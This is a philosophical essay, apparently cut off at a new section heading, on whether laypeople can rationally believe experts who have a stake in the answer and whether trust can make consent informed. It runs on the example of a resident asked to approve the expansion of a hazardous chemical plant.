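# Relying on experts who have a stake in the answer, and whether trust in them can make consent informed

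## How people depend on experts, and how trust differs from reliance

People often learn about a risk from the party that wants to impose it on them. A patient hears about the dangers of an operation from the surgeon who would perform it, and a town hears about a chemical works from the company that wants to build it. Epistemologists, who study when a belief is justified, ask when one person may believe something on another's word. Ethicists ask when a person's agreement makes it permissible to do something to her that would otherwise wrong her. Both questions arise together when she has to take the word of the party that needs her agreement.

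Suppose the operator of a plant that stores toxic gas wants to enlarge it. The operator tells a woman who lives next door that the plant will be safe, and asks her to sign a form agreeing to the work. She is not an engineer and has never been inside the plant. Is it reasonable for her to believe the operator? If she signs because she believes the operator, has she given informed consent? The answers to these questions can differ. She might have excellent reasons to believe the operator and still not know what a leak would do to her lungs. Or the operator might give her a complete and accurate account of the dangers, but she might have no good reason to believe it because she knows what the operator stands to gain.

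The operator gives the resident testimony, meaning statements from another party that we take as a reason to believe what was said. The operator is an interested expert, one who knows the subject better than the audience and gains or loses by what the audience believes. The resident is a layperson, someone who cannot assess the expert's evidence directly.

### Why deferring to experts can be rational

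The philosopher John Hardwig began *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) with a list of things he believed without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. He could imagine what it would take to gather the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because there is too much evidence and life is too short. His title refers to believing something on another person's word because one lacks the evidence or the training to judge it.

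Hardwig imagines an expert, A, who has evidence for some claim p, where evidence means anything that counts toward establishing that p is true. B, a layperson, has no such evidence but has good reason to think that A has carried out the inquiry that produces it. Hardwig argues that B then has good reason to believe p, even if B has not done the inquiry, could not do it, cannot judge its merits and may not even understand how the findings bear on p. If we denied that B's belief is rational, he thinks, we would have to call a very large share of the beliefs in any complex culture irrational. We would also have to accept that the more a culture knows, the less rational its members become, since each of them holds a shrinking part of the evidence.

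B could perhaps study any single subject himself, as the resident could by taking a degree in chemical engineering. But someone who tried to do this for every subject would end up, in Hardwig's words, with "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested, and therefore irrational beliefs". Asking a second expert about the first helps to weed out quacks, but it only lengthens the chain of dependence. B can also raise objections, but only someone with A's training can tell whether an objection is any good, so B may have to accept that his objection has failed even while it still seems good to him.

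Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, which the journal received in 1983. About 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years just collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

The operator surely knows more about the plant than the resident does, but Hardwig allows an exception to deferring to experts, and it covers the operator. A layperson may rationally refuse to defer on the ground that the expert is not a disinterested witness, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig notes that such attacks on the person are much more damaging when a layperson makes them than when a peer does. Peers can test an argument on its merits and will detect the bias of whoever offers it, so the bias matters less. The resident cannot test the operator's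 argument and has to ask about the person making it instead.

The exception takes up about a paragraph of the paper, but it matters more than the rule when experts have a stake in the answer. Hardwig says that such a stake sometimes justifies refusal, but he doesn't say how large it must be or what the layperson should believe after refusing. The operator's motive to mislead the resident doesn't make her own hunch about the plant any better informed. Hardwig advises suspending belief, if possible, when experts disagree and nobody can rank them. That seems right for the resident too, unless she can find someone else to ask.

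### Whether an expert's word is evidence

Hardwig also made the odder claim that B's good reasons for believing p are evidence only that A knows what he is talking about, not evidence for p. He argued that the case for p gets no stronger when B learns that A has evidence, and that every chain of authority has to end in somebody who has the evidence itself.

Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, replied that the layperson does have evidence, because a good reason to believe that the expert has good reason to believe p is itself evidence for p. Alvin Goldman's tests for choosing between rival experts similarly rely on what the layperson can find out about the experts. Almassi also found a tension within Hardwig's view. Experts get most of what they tell laypeople from colleagues. If testimony is never evidence, then the expert has no evidence for those claims either,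 and the layperson is wrong to think otherwise. She would then lose her reason for deferring in many of the ordinary cases that Hardwig wanted to defend.

Luca Moretti, in *Evidence of expert’s evidence is evidence*, put the reply into the language of probability. Let E stand for "the expert has asserted p" and K for "the expert has evidence strong enough to support belief in p". Moretti counts something as evidence for p if learning it raises the probability that the layperson should give to p. Drawing on a theorem by Tomoji Shogenji and William Roche, he shows that E is evidence for p when

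- E makes K more probable;
- K makes p more probable; and
- E does not make p less probable once the layperson knows whether K is true.

It is easy to see why in the simplest case, where the assertion bears on p only by way of K. The layperson's probability for p is then

Pr(p) = Pr(p given not-K) + Pr(K) × [Pr(p given K) − Pr(p given not-K)].

The difference in the square brackets is positive because of the middle condition, and hearing the expert changes only Pr(K) in the formula. So if the assertion makes it more likely that the expert has good evidence, it also makes p more likely.

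The formula also shows how a stake in the answer weakens an expert's word as evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the resident thinks there is an even chance that whoever is speaking has solid evidence of safety. She gives "the plant is safe" a probability of 95 per cent if that evidence exists and 60 per cent if it doesn't, so her starting probability is 77.5 per cent. A neutral inspector would say "safe" whenever he had the evidence, and one time in ten when he didn't. If he says it, her confidence should rise to about 92 per cent. The operator would also say "safe" whenever it had the evidence, but nine times in ten when it didn't. Its assurance is still evidence, but so weak that it should raise her confidence only to about 78 per cent, a gain of less than one point.

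An assurance can be a reason to doubt the claim it makes. Moretti points out that unusual background information can turn an expert's statement into a defeater, a reason that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. If the resident knows that the operator issues safety statements only in the week after something has gone wrong, a new statement should make her worry about safety.

Moretti concedes that Hardwig may have meant evidence for a whole community of inquirers. An expert's say-so adds nothing to that community's evidence beyond the findings it rests on. On that reading the no-evidence claim may stand, but it is not much use to the resident, who has to decide as an individual whether to sign.

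Moretti limits the argument to claims in natural science and mathematics, where an expert's assertion does not help make the claim true or false. "The plant will be safe" fits that description only in part. It is a claim about pressure and corrosion, but also about whether, over the coming decades, the operator will replace the valves, train the night shift, and stop production when a gauge looks wrong. To believe it, the resident has to count on the operator's conduct as well as its knowledge.

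### Trust and mere reliance

Relying on someone or something means acting on the expectation that they will behave in a certain way, whatever the reason. People rely on bridges and tide tables, for example. Trusting someone means relying on them and also holding them answerable, so that a failure counts as a betrayal and not only as a disappointment.

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes trust from reliance in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Suppose a town discovers that somebody has been poisoning the goods at the local shop. People may have no choice but to keep buying there. They can rely on the new security guards to frighten the poisoner off, and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to make him careful. None of this requires trust. For Baier, trusting someone means depending on his good will toward us, rather than on his habits, his fears or any other motive he could have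 while wishing us ill. Kant's neighbours set their day by his walks. If he had overslept, they would have been disappointed in him but not let down, because they relied only on his habits.

Anyone who depends on another person's good will is vulnerable to its limits. Baier defines trust, as a first approximation, as accepting that another person could harm us through ill will or indifference but not expecting her to. Baier adds that we usually trust someone *with* something, which leaves that person some discretion in looking after it. The resident who trusts the operator leaves her health in its care, including in situations that no permit or contract covers.

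In 1994, Richard Holton argued that to trust someone is to rely on her from a "participant stance", ready to feel betrayed if she fails and grateful if she comes through. A climber who thinks a rope and a partner's hand are equally strong may still have a reason to take the hand, because doing so develops the relationship a little. Katherine Hawley later questioned the link between betrayal and trust using the case of Judas. Jesus knew what Judas would do and so could not have trusted him to do otherwise, yet Judas betrayed him. A sense of betrayal therefore does not prove that there was trust beforehand.

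Berislav Marušić, in *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance*, finds it puzzling that trust should be a kind of reliance, because reliance responds to practical reasons and trust does not. If the resident can't afford to move, she has a strong practical reason to go on living as though the plant were safe, but that gives her no reason to believe that it is. Kelsall, in *Towards a Non-Reliance Commitment Account of Trust* (2024), drops the reliance requirement and treats trust as a belief about what would happen if one relied on the other party. Whether or not trust is a kind of reliance, an observer who sees people go on living next to a hazardous plant cannot infer that they believe the people who run it.

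### What happens to trust when interests conflict

Philosophers disagree about what trust adds to reliance, and most of the disagreement concerns motives. The disagreement is therefore relevant when an operator profits from the resident's signature.

Russell Hardin took the strictest view, describing trustworthiness as "encapsulated interest". As Maria Banu explains it, we trust others if we think it is in their interest to take our interests, in the relevant matter, into their own. On this account, people can be trustworthy out of self-interest, but not if their interests are, all things considered, opposed to ours. An operator that gains from saying "safe" whether or not the plant is safe has not taken the resident's interest into its own, so she would be mistaken to trust it. Hardin also holds that trust is rational only when it rests on evidence that the other party is trustworthy.

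An operator that plans to stay for forty years, hires locally and needs the council's permits may well have an interest in keeping its neighbours safe and staying on good terms with them. Hardin would call confidence on that basis trust, while Baier would call it reliance, like shoppers' reliance on a shopkeeper's love of profit. The difference is partly verbal, but it also affects what a resident needs to find out. Once she has worked out the operator's incentives, her inquiry is finished if Hardin is right, but if Baier is right she still doesn't know whether the operator would protect her when those incentives no longer favoured it. Baier's shopkeeper wants his customers to come to no harm, at least as long as that doesn't reduce his profit, but the trouble with a hazardous plant starts when safety does reduce profit.

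In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, Karen Jones argues that a trustworthy person is competent and is moved directly by the knowledge that someone is counting on her. She gets there by comparing the ways in which one thing can depend on another. A town can build embankments against a river, but the river doesn't respond to the town's plans. Share traders do respond to one another's plans, since each tries to guess what the rest will do, but none of them sells or holds because somebody else needs him to. A trustworthy person treats your dependence on her as a reason to act. An operator with a financial stake could meet this standard, but it would have to speak or act differently because the residents are counting on it, even when that is expensive. An operator that studies how residents will react to a safety statement, and words the statement accordingly, is responding to them only as the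 traders respond to one another.

Hawley rejected the focus on motives. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, she held that trust differs from reliance because it involves a commitment by the person trusted. In her example, you regularly bring too much lunch to work and a colleague comes to count on the leftovers. If you bring nothing one day, she goes hungry but has no grounds for complaint. Now suppose you enjoy eating together, you tell her your plans for tomorrow's lunch, and she says she is looking forward to it. If that amounts to a commitment, Hawley says, it seems reasonable for her to feel betrayed and expect an apology when you bring nothing.

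On Hawley's account, a conflict of interest does not rule out trust. People often make commitments to those whose interests differ from theirs, and many contracts exist for that reason. Once the operator has told the resident that it will keep the plant safe, she can trust it to do so, and it can betray her. She can also take Holton's participant stance toward the operator, whatever its motives. But this shows only that trust is possible, not that it is wise, since the operator's interests are a reason to doubt that it will keep its commitment.

 

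Trust also changes how people interpret later evidence. Jones wrote elsewhere that the optimism in trust "restricts the inferences we will make about the likely actions of another" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). This is mostly good between friends, but a resident who trusts the operator may assume that an alarm at night is a drill, while a neighbour who merely relies on the operator would call the inspector.

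### Whether anyone can trust a company

All these accounts start from dealings between persons, but the operator is a company. In 2017, Hawley herself doubted that anyone can trust a group, as distinct from relying on it. In *Trusting groups*, Bennett (2023) sets out Hawley's reasons and answers them. One reason concerns testimony. When a person tells you something, she chooses her words and takes responsibility for them, and some philosophers think this is what entitles you to believe her. Hawley argued that a company's statements come out of internal mechanisms, and that nobody chooses them freely in the way a person chooses her words.

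Bennett's answer uses a case very close to the resident's, in which there are rumours that a factory is polluting the water. A local person can read the company's public commitments and take it at its word, read the evidence it has submitted to the regulator, or test the waste water, alone or with neighbours who pay for the expertise. The particular danger in taking the company's word is that it may have chosen its words to mislead her. Bennett argues that if a company can mislead on purpose, it makes sense to ask whether its word deserves trust. This seems right, but it establishes only that companies can lie, which most residents would already have accepted.

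Hawley's other reason concerns blame. If trust involves a readiness to feel betrayed, the trusted party must be a fitting target for that feeling. BP's negligence in the Deepwater Horizon oil spill killed 11 workers, and people were furious with BP. But some philosophers hold that to resent a wrongdoer is to demand that it feel the pain it caused, and a company feels nothing. Others reply that a company can have a working equivalent of guilt, or point to data on British banks suggesting that people are commonly angry with the banks and not just the bankers. Bennett thinks Hawley's doubts about blaming groups have some merit, and he defends trust in companies by appealing instead to commitment, which Hawley used to explain trust between people. On Bennett's view, trust in a group rests on a favourable judgement of its commitments and its capacity to act on them.

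The resident may not need to settle this. She can rely on the operator's fear of lawsuits, or of losing its reputation, as Baier's shoppers rely on the poisoner's fear of the guards, and such reliance can justify a belief. In the invented numbers, the operator's word was nearly worthless because it would say "safe" in nine cases out of ten without the evidence. If the threat of ruinous damages brings that down to one in ten, its word becomes as good as the inspector's and should raise her confidence to about 92 per cent, even if the operator doesn't care about her at all. If it misleads her anyway, she has misjudged its incentives, which is a different error from misplacing her trust.

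A penalty deters a lie only if the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the penalty exceeds the gain from the lie. If a false assurance is worth 10 million to the operator, the fine is 50 million and the chance of discovery is one in ten, the expected fine is only 5 million, so lying pays. *Believing on Trust* (Kappel 2014) discusses a later paper by Hardwig on whether scientists could rely on one another's self-interest instead of trusting one another's character. Hardwig thought they often could not, because exposure is too rare and the same people deal with each other too seldom. He concluded that a scientific community has no alternative to trust. A gas explosion is hard to hide, so fear of liability may work well there, but a slow leak that makes people ill twenty years later is closer to Hardwig's case. Fear of penalties also has no effect on the many small decisions that no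 outsider will ever review, which are the decisions that Baier's kind of trust leaves to the other party's discretion.

Some public relations scholars have reached a similar view from the perspective of organisations that seek trust. Barnoy (2026), in *Trustless strategic communication*, challenges the field's assumption that organisations need trust to succeed and should always try to win it, and offers a framework for reliance where trust is low.

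Onora O'Neill, a British philosopher who has written on both trust and medical consent, has argued that we should aim for well-placed trust, which people give to the trustworthy and withhold from the rest, rather than for more trust. An operator that successfully reassures its neighbours has increased trust in the town, but whether this benefits them depends on the condition of its valves. Trusting an honest operator by chance is not enough either. Jones points out that someone who trusts a trustworthy person without having a reason to is right about the person but still unjustified. Residents need some way to tell good operators from bad ones, and a reassuring manner doesn't provide it, because both can adopt one.

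### What valid consent does

The resident's belief in what the operator tells her does not by itself give it permission to expose her to danger. Valid consent releases another person from a duty not to do something to the person who consents. Without it, a surgeon's incision may be battery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how the requirement became dominant in medicine during the twentieth century, replacing an ethos based on trust in physicians' decisions. Medical consent must be voluntary, sufficiently informed, and given by someone capable of making the decision. If the resident's signature meets the corresponding standard, it releases the operator from its duty not to expose her to the danger. Otherwise, the operator still has that duty, however sincerely she believed what it told her.

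## When the word of an expert with a stake justifies belief

Philosophers who write about testimony usually begin with an easier case than the resident's. A passer-by tells a visitor the way to the station. He has no reason to mislead her, and he needs no training to know the way. Philosophers still disagree about what makes it reasonable for her to believe him.

### Two views of testimony

Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what someone tells her unless she has a reason not to. On this view, testimony is a basic source of justified belief, like sight or memory. Tyler Burge thinks a person is entitled to accept any claim she understands that someone presents as true, unless she has stronger reasons against it. Reductionists hold that a hearer also needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, which she must get from her own observation, memory and inference.

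Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, questions the usual objection to reductionism, which is that nobody, least of all a child, has observed enough to vouch for everything they have learned from others. Small children mostly hear people talk about things in plain view, such as the cat or the toy under the piano, and they can see that the speaker sees them too. That may give them decent evidence early on that people usually know what they are talking about. Goldman leaves the dispute open, because what a hearer learns about a particular speaker matters whether or not reductionism is true. In his example, you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while somebody nearby describes the passing traffic. You may well be entitled to believe him at first, but not once you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold.

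A stake is a bit like the blindfold, but it casts doubt on the speaker's honesty or impartiality rather than his eyesight. Non-reductionists have to say when a stake is a reason not to believe him, and reductionists have to say how much evidence of reliability would make up for it. The resident can't settle her own case just by choosing one of these views.

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, thinks cases like hers are too common to treat as exceptions. He uses the term "strategic expertise" for cases where one party knows far more than the other about a whole subject, both of them know this, and their interests are imperfectly aligned, enough to give the layperson some reason for doubt. One of his examples is a doctor who wants a patient to accept that a bad outcome was just bad luck. Guerrero compares believing such speakers to looking around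 in a house of mirrors. He thinks a hearer is justified in believing them only after she has looked into their incentives, competence and honesty, so he sides with the reductionists, at least for these cases.

Guerrero also denies that an expert's word alone gives the listener knowledge in these settings, even when the expert knows the truth and tells it. His argument relies on a "safety" condition, under which you know something only if you could not easily have been wrong about it. Suppose the operator has tested every valve and truthfully reports that the plant is safe. If the resident would have believed a lying operator just as readily, then on his view she is right by luck. Whether she could easily have been wrong depends on which other situations could easily have arisen. One could reply that if this particular operator would never have lied, she was never in danger of error. Guerrero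 considers this reply in a note, but doubts that she has knowledge when she can't tell good experts from bad ones. His doubt seems right for someone deciding whether to sign a form, because, as Karen Jones pointed out, that person needs a reason to trust even an honest operator.

### What an assurance adds

Paul Faulkner describes the underlying difficulty as a problem of cooperation. Hearers want the truth, while speakers want influence, which they get when people believe them. Often the two aims fit together, as they do when the visitor asks for the station. But a speaker can have influence without telling the truth, so a hearer who knows only that somebody wants her to believe something does not yet have a reason to believe it. Faulkner thinks trust can itself supply a reason, so she does not always need a track record. If the resident depends on the operator's word, and the operator can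 see that she does, she may presume that it will treat her dependence as a reason to be truthful. This is close to what Jones means by trustworthiness. However, a large stake on the operator's part is evidence against that presumption.

Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman think Faulkner's problem leaves out what a speaker does in telling somebody something. Moran contrasts telling with leaving evidence, such as a footprint, which shows that someone passed by whether or not he meant it to. When the operator tells the resident that the plant is safe, it knowingly takes responsibility for the claim's truth, and Moran thinks this gives her a reason to believe the claim that she could not get from merely observing the operator. Hinchman thinks telling is an invitation to trust, and that a hearer who accepts it from a trustworthy speaker is entitled to believe what she is told. Philosophers call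 their position the assurance view.

Suppose the operator gives its word that the plant is safe, but through a subsidiary that owns nothing and will close next year. The resident has an assurance, and a right to complain if it proves false, but it is hard to see how the assurance makes the plant any more likely to be safe. Jennifer Lackey raises a general version of this worry. A neighbour who overhears the operator's promise has not been assured of anything, yet he seems to have as much reason to believe it as the resident does. Apparently the speaker's reliability justifies them both. Moran accepts that an assurance counts as a reason only if the speaker is also knowledgeable and reliable, but the operator's stake puts its reliability in question.

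Enforceable assurances are different. Guerrero mentions malpractice suits, lawyers who get paid only if they win, and the story that Chinese airline officials responsible for protecting the airline's computers against the date change at the end of 1999 had to be in the air at midnight. The equivalent here would be plant managers who move their families to the resident's street. Such arrangements require an outcome that outsiders can observe, such as whether a plane stays in the air. Guerrero also points out that they do less to justify trust in an expert's word than to make it unnecessary. Giving an unenforceable assurance may still lead a conscientious operator to take more care over what it says, but the resident can count on that only if she already has reason to think the operator is conscientious.

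### Whether a conflict of interest defeats belief

In *Caveat Auditor* ("let the hearer beware", 2024), Justin McBrayer argues that a conflict of interest is a defeater for belief based on testimony. His main example is a used car salesman who wants the highest price he can get, while the buyer wants to know the car's condition. Because the salesman does better when she fails to find out, McBrayer concludes that she should lower her trust in what he says. If a speaker's incentives matched her goal of learning the truth, she should raise her trust, and if they neither helped nor hindered that goal, she should keep it at a middling level. Brecka (2024) sets out and replies to McBrayer's argument in *Epistemic Autonomy, Trust, and Conflicts of Interest*.

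McBrayer distinguishes the incentive to say something from the incentive to get others to believe it. An engineer who keeps his job by repeating the company's claims gains whether or not the neighbours believe him, while the company gains only if they do.

McBrayer thinks that when interests conflict, the speaker's expertise makes their word less trustworthy, rather than partly offsetting their motive, because experts are better at deceiving. The car salesman knows which faults a buyer will notice on a test drive and which will show up in six months. Guerrero makes the related point that hearers have more trouble judging whether a specialist claim is plausible, or finding anyone else to confirm it.

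McBrayer is surely right about a salesman who has decided to cheat. But the buyer doesn't know whether the salesman has decided to cheat, and if he hasn't, his knowledge makes his advice worth having. An honest amateur would miss the worn brakes. So expertise makes it more important to judge the speaker's motives correctly, and it counts against belief only when the incentive to mislead is strong enough to outweigh his other reasons for speaking. Brecka notes that a conflict of interest usually takes away the reason to believe a source without showing that the claim is false, so it doesn't support the opposite belief either.

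Brecka asks whether McBrayer means that a conflict of interest is one reason among several to lower trust, or that it obliges the hearer to lower it. An obligation in every case looks too strong, because almost every speaker has some interest in what others believe. But saying only that conflicts are a reason gives little guidance. Brecka tentatively proposes that a hearer must lower her trust because of a conflict if and only if she is in a position to know that the conflict exists.

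Brecka departs from McBrayer, who holds that merely believing in a conflict is enough to require a person to lower her trust. Suppose a man who doesn't work at a car lot, and gains nothing from its sales, wears the staff's hat and shirt, chats with customers, and calls himself "something of a salesman". A buyer takes him for a salesman when he tells her that a car has good brakes. Brecka says that she isn't required to lower her trust, since nobody can know about a conflict that doesn't exist, though nobody could blame her if she did. In another case the man is a salesman and all the evidence shows it, but the buyer wants to see the best in people and takes him for a helpful passer-by. Brecka's view is that she is required to lower her trust even though she doesn't believe there is a conflict.

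The verdict on the buyer who ignores the signs is convincing. The verdict about the hat is harder to accept as advice, because the buyer's only evidence suggests that the man is a salesman. Brecka softens it by allowing that the same evidence might require her to doubt him on some other ground. A real salesman who gives no sign of being one poses a more serious difficulty. Brecka first says that the buyer should lower her trust but has an excuse for not doing so, then concedes in a note that she may not be in a position to know, in which case she need not lower it. The resident is in the same position if the operator secretly pays a consultant who presents himself as independent. Her belief in what he says may be justified, which is why the operator benefits from keeping the payment secret.

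Distrust can also wrong someone. Brecka quotes Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that "It is an insult and may be an injury not to be believed." If we discount what a speaker says because he gains from it, we at least implicitly accuse him of bad faith. A. K. Flowerree calls this "psychologizing" and allows it only when we are in a position to know that the other person is in bad faith. Brecka similarly suggests that a hearer may lower his trust only when he is in a position to know about the conflict of interest.

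A conflict of interest is easier to know about than bad faith, and the resident usually knows only about the conflict. If Flowerree's test applied to her, she would have to take the operator's word until she caught it lying. But she can probably doubt the operator's judgement without calling it a liar, because interests can distort the opinions of sincere people, as Goldman points out. She can also truthfully say that she can't tell honest operators from the others. An honest operator may still feel insulted, but it can answer with evidence, and she will be the one breathing the gas if she trusts an operator out of courtesy and is wrong.

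### Why those who know often have a stake

Guerrero (2021), in *The Interested Expert Problem and the Epistemology of Juries*, gives reasons to think that ignoring experts who have a stake and listening only to the rest can throw away much of the available knowledge. He uses "interested expert" more widely, for anyone who knows an unusual amount about a question and also has distinctive values or preferences about it that others could reasonably not share.

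An expert's knowledge and stake in the answer are often connected. Sometimes one experience produces both, as when a woman survives sexual assault and learns from it how victims behave and how badly institutions respond. Sometimes people learn because they care. Guerrero describes an insurance saleswoman whose love of bees has led her to study them around the world and campaign against certain pesticides. And sometimes people come to care because of what they learn, like a lung specialist who starts campaigning for stricter regulation of cigarettes after years of treating cancer patients.

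American lawyers can remove potential jurors who are close to the subject of a case, either by persuading the judge that they may be biased or by using one of a limited number of challenges that require no reason. Guerrero thinks that trials lose knowledge as a result. He borrows the case of a sailor accused of threatening to stick a knife in another sailor's guts and turn it around three times. Jurors who don't know how people talk on the waterfront could easily mistake this for a real threat, so being too far from a subject can also mislead a juror. Nor does caring about an issue necessarily make someone careless about the facts. A person who wants to reduce sexual assault, for example, has no interest in convicting the wrong man.

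His defence covers only what he calls broad interests, which are interests in what is good for the community or the world. He accepts that courts should exclude people with a narrow interest, meaning one in their own wealth or health or that of close friends and family. Some of these people know useful things, but he thinks the danger of distortion is too great. The operator's interest is plainly narrow, yet the operator has a near monopoly on knowledge of its own plant, because the people who have repaired those valves for twenty years are on its payroll. The resident can't replace them the way a court can replace a juror who is the defendant's brother.

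A jury also has protections that the resident, who decides alone, lacks. Guerrero would enlarge juries from 12 members to 15 and let 13 of them convict, so that one or two biased members could not block a verdict. The resident can listen to the operator's engineers without deferring to them, and use what they say to work out what somebody else should check. Guerrero says the problem is most acute when everyone with the relevant expertise has a stake in the same answer, which leaves nobody else to check their claims.

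### Checking experts who share the same stake

Suppose that the only engineers who understand the resident's kind of plant work for the operator, for companies that build such plants, or for consultancies that both of them hire. All of them gain if the public thinks these plants safe. Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between two rival experts:

- the arguments they give;
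- whether other experts agree with them;
- what third parties think of their expertise, including their credentials;
- their interests and biases; and
- their track records.

He designed the list for disagreements, and several items on it lose most of their value when there is no rival.

Goldman suggests that even a layperson who can't judge an argument on its merits can notice which of two experts answers every objection and which leaves the other's points unanswered. That is some indication of who knows more, although he warns that polish can mislead. The resident's engineers don't object to one another, so she can't compare them this way. She could watch them answer a local campaigner's questions, but the campaigner may not know what to ask. Guerrero adds that a good coach would train an expert to reply confidently to every objection, even those he had no answer to.

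Agreement looks more promising, since fifty engineers seem better than one. Goldman shows with a short piece of probability theory why they might not be. Let H be the hypothesis that the plant is safe, X the fact that one expert believes it, and Y the fact that another does too. The weight of their joint opinion depends on the ratio

[Pr(X given H) ÷ Pr(X given not-H)] × [Pr(Y given X and H) ÷ Pr(Y given X and not-H)].

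The left-hand bracket measures how strongly X's word alone supports H. If the other expert is as likely to follow X when H is false as when it is true, the right-hand bracket equals one and his agreement adds nothing. Goldman's example is a guru with slavish followers, but the same holds for a follower who agrees with X only 40 per cent of the time, if that figure is the same whether H is true or false.

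Goldman discusses what experts believe, but the resident hears only what they say, and the two can differ when the experts share a stake. Fifty engineers could each do their own calculations, reach different private conclusions, and all announce that the plant is safe because their livelihoods depend on it. Although none copied another, their statements would be as uninformative as those of the guru's followers. Guerrero accordingly treats consensus as a guard against self-interest only if the experts don't all have the same incentives.

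Credentials still give the resident some evidence of an engineer's competence. Elizabeth Anderson ranks experts from people with a first degree, through those with doctorates and active researchers, up to winners of major grants and awards. An engineer near the top of this ranking probably knows whether the plant is safe. But Guerrero thinks credentials are very little help in judging whether he will tell her, since professional bodies tend to punish only flagrant misconduct. In the resident's case, the people who award the credentials also come from the industry.

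Looking at interests and biases helps most when one expert has them and the other doesn't. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Someone who had both kinds of study would know which to prefer. The resident has only the equivalent of the company studies. She learns that she should discount what she hears, but she doesn't learn what anyone else would have told her. Goldman considers a bias shared across a whole field more serious than a bribe, partly because outsiders find it so hard to see.

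The remaining source is the expert's track record, which he thinks may be the best. Only an astronomer can predict today that there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there can check the prediction on the day. Laypeople can therefore verify expertise they don't share, without knowing anything about the expert's motives. If the operator promised ten years ago that noise and emissions would stay below certain levels, and independent monitors confirm that they have, the resident has reason to believe its next promise about noise and emissions.

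She has much less reason to believe its promise about explosions, though rare disasters are what she most needs to know about. A plant with a one in 200 chance of a major leak each year has about a 90 per cent chance of going twenty years without one. For a plant ten times safer, the chance is about 99 per cent. Twenty years without a major leak are therefore nearly as likely at the dangerous plant as at the safe one.

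Laypeople can also check an expert's record of honesty. Guerrero builds on Anderson's criteria for judging honesty and responsibility, listing warning signs such as cherry-picked data, a refusal to release methods or unfavourable results, evasion of peer review, claims repeated after someone has publicly refuted them, and opinions for hire. These signs are more useful than the other kinds of evidence when all the experts share a stake, because the resident doesn't need a rival expert to notice that the operator won't publish its inspection reports. But an expert's record may be clean only because nobody has looked. Anderson thinks laypeople can find much of what they need on the internet, while Guerrero is sceptical because the information there is patchy and often the product of image management. He proposes a public database of experts' records, from which courts and journalists could pick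 names at random, but concedes that it would work less well where all the experts in a field have similar biases.

### Whether laypeople can use such tests

Neil Levy argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (*Erkenntnis*, 2024) that laypeople can't apply Goldman's tests without the expertise they lack. To judge whether agreement among experts counts as evidence, they have to know whether the experts reached their views independently. But good scientists routinely defer to one another, and only someone who knows the field can tell proper deference from groupthink. An expert's success is often just as hard to judge. For example, a driver can tell that her new brakes work but not whether the old ones needed replacing.

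Levy compares a layperson who judges such matters to an "epistemic trespasser", an expert who makes judgments outside his own field. If we should distrust a virologist's verdict on economic policy, he argues, we should also distrust a novice's verdict on virology or economic policy. He accepts that people use the tests, but thinks they use them to extend trust from sources they already accept to new ones, so people who start out trusting the wrong sources will end up trusting more of them. Climate sceptics also check credentials, and they find them, because the campaign against climate science recruited a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences.

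His argument is about long-running disputes with qualified people on both sides. The resident has no dispute to judge, and she can easily find out some of what she needs to know, such as who pays the engineers, without knowing any chemistry. She can also conclude that she has no good grounds for believing any of the experts without deciding which of them is right. Laypeople may be better at noticing that a reason is missing than at ranking the reasons they have.

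But suspicion that is so easy to raise is also easy to abuse. Levy observes that climate sceptics in turn accuse climate scientists of self-interest, since they depend on grants and care about prestige. If any shared interest were enough to suspend belief, we could believe hardly any science. The layperson has to judge how strong an interest is and whether it rewards one particular answer. A climate scientist needs grants but could also win fame by overturning the consensus, whereas the operator's engineers gain nothing by finding that the plant is unsafe. Levy would reply that even this comparison takes expertise, since finding evidence against a consensus might require years of work and the help of many laboratories, which dissenters could struggle to get. That is a fair point about climate science, but the resident's case is simpler, because the operator wants her signature and will get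 it only if she is told that the plant is safe.

### Statements against interest

Sometimes the operator's stake makes its word more believable. If it tells the neighbours that a relief valve has failed an inspection and that it will stop production for a month, it is making a statement against interest, one that harms the speaker's interests if people believe it. The desire for profit could lead the operator to give a false reassurance but not to raise a false alarm, so the valve probably did fail. The neighbours don't have to compare experts to infer this, so they can infer it even if every engineer in the country has the same stake.

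American courts use the same reasoning. They normally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof of what it asserts. But when the speaker is unavailable to testify, the Federal Rules of Evidence allow statements so contrary to his financial or legal interests that a reasonable person would have made them only if he believed them true.

The Supreme Court narrowed this exception in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had caught a man with cocaine in his car, and he admitted his own part but said the drugs belonged to Williamson. The Court held that the exception covered only the remarks that incriminated the speaker himself, not the rest of the confession. It observed that mixing falsehoods with damaging truths is an effective way to lie. Similarly, if the operator's leaflet admits to three small spills in the loading bay and says that the main tank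 cannot fail, the admission gives the resident no reason to believe the claim about the tank.

She also has to be right about where the operator's interest lies. Announcing that the old tanks are reaching the end of their lives sounds like it goes against the operator's interest, but the operator wants to enlarge the plant, and the announcement is also an argument for building new tanks. Companies that fear lawsuits may list every conceivable danger so that nobody can later claim ignorance, and the list does them little harm if nobody reads it. A warning that the law compels them to print is weaker evidence of candour than one they volunteer. Even when a statement does harm the speaker, that shows only that he is sincere. An engineer who loses his job for saying that the tank will burst may have miscalculated.

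Admissions of this kind are credible because they hurt the operator, but they are also rare for the same reason, so the resident can't take the operator's silence as a sign that there is nothing to admit. An admission can only give her reason to think the plant is more dangerous. For similarly strong evidence that it is safe, she would need to hear it from someone who stands to lose by saying so, such as an engineer working for a law firm that hopes to sue the operator.

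## Whether trust can replace understanding in valid consent

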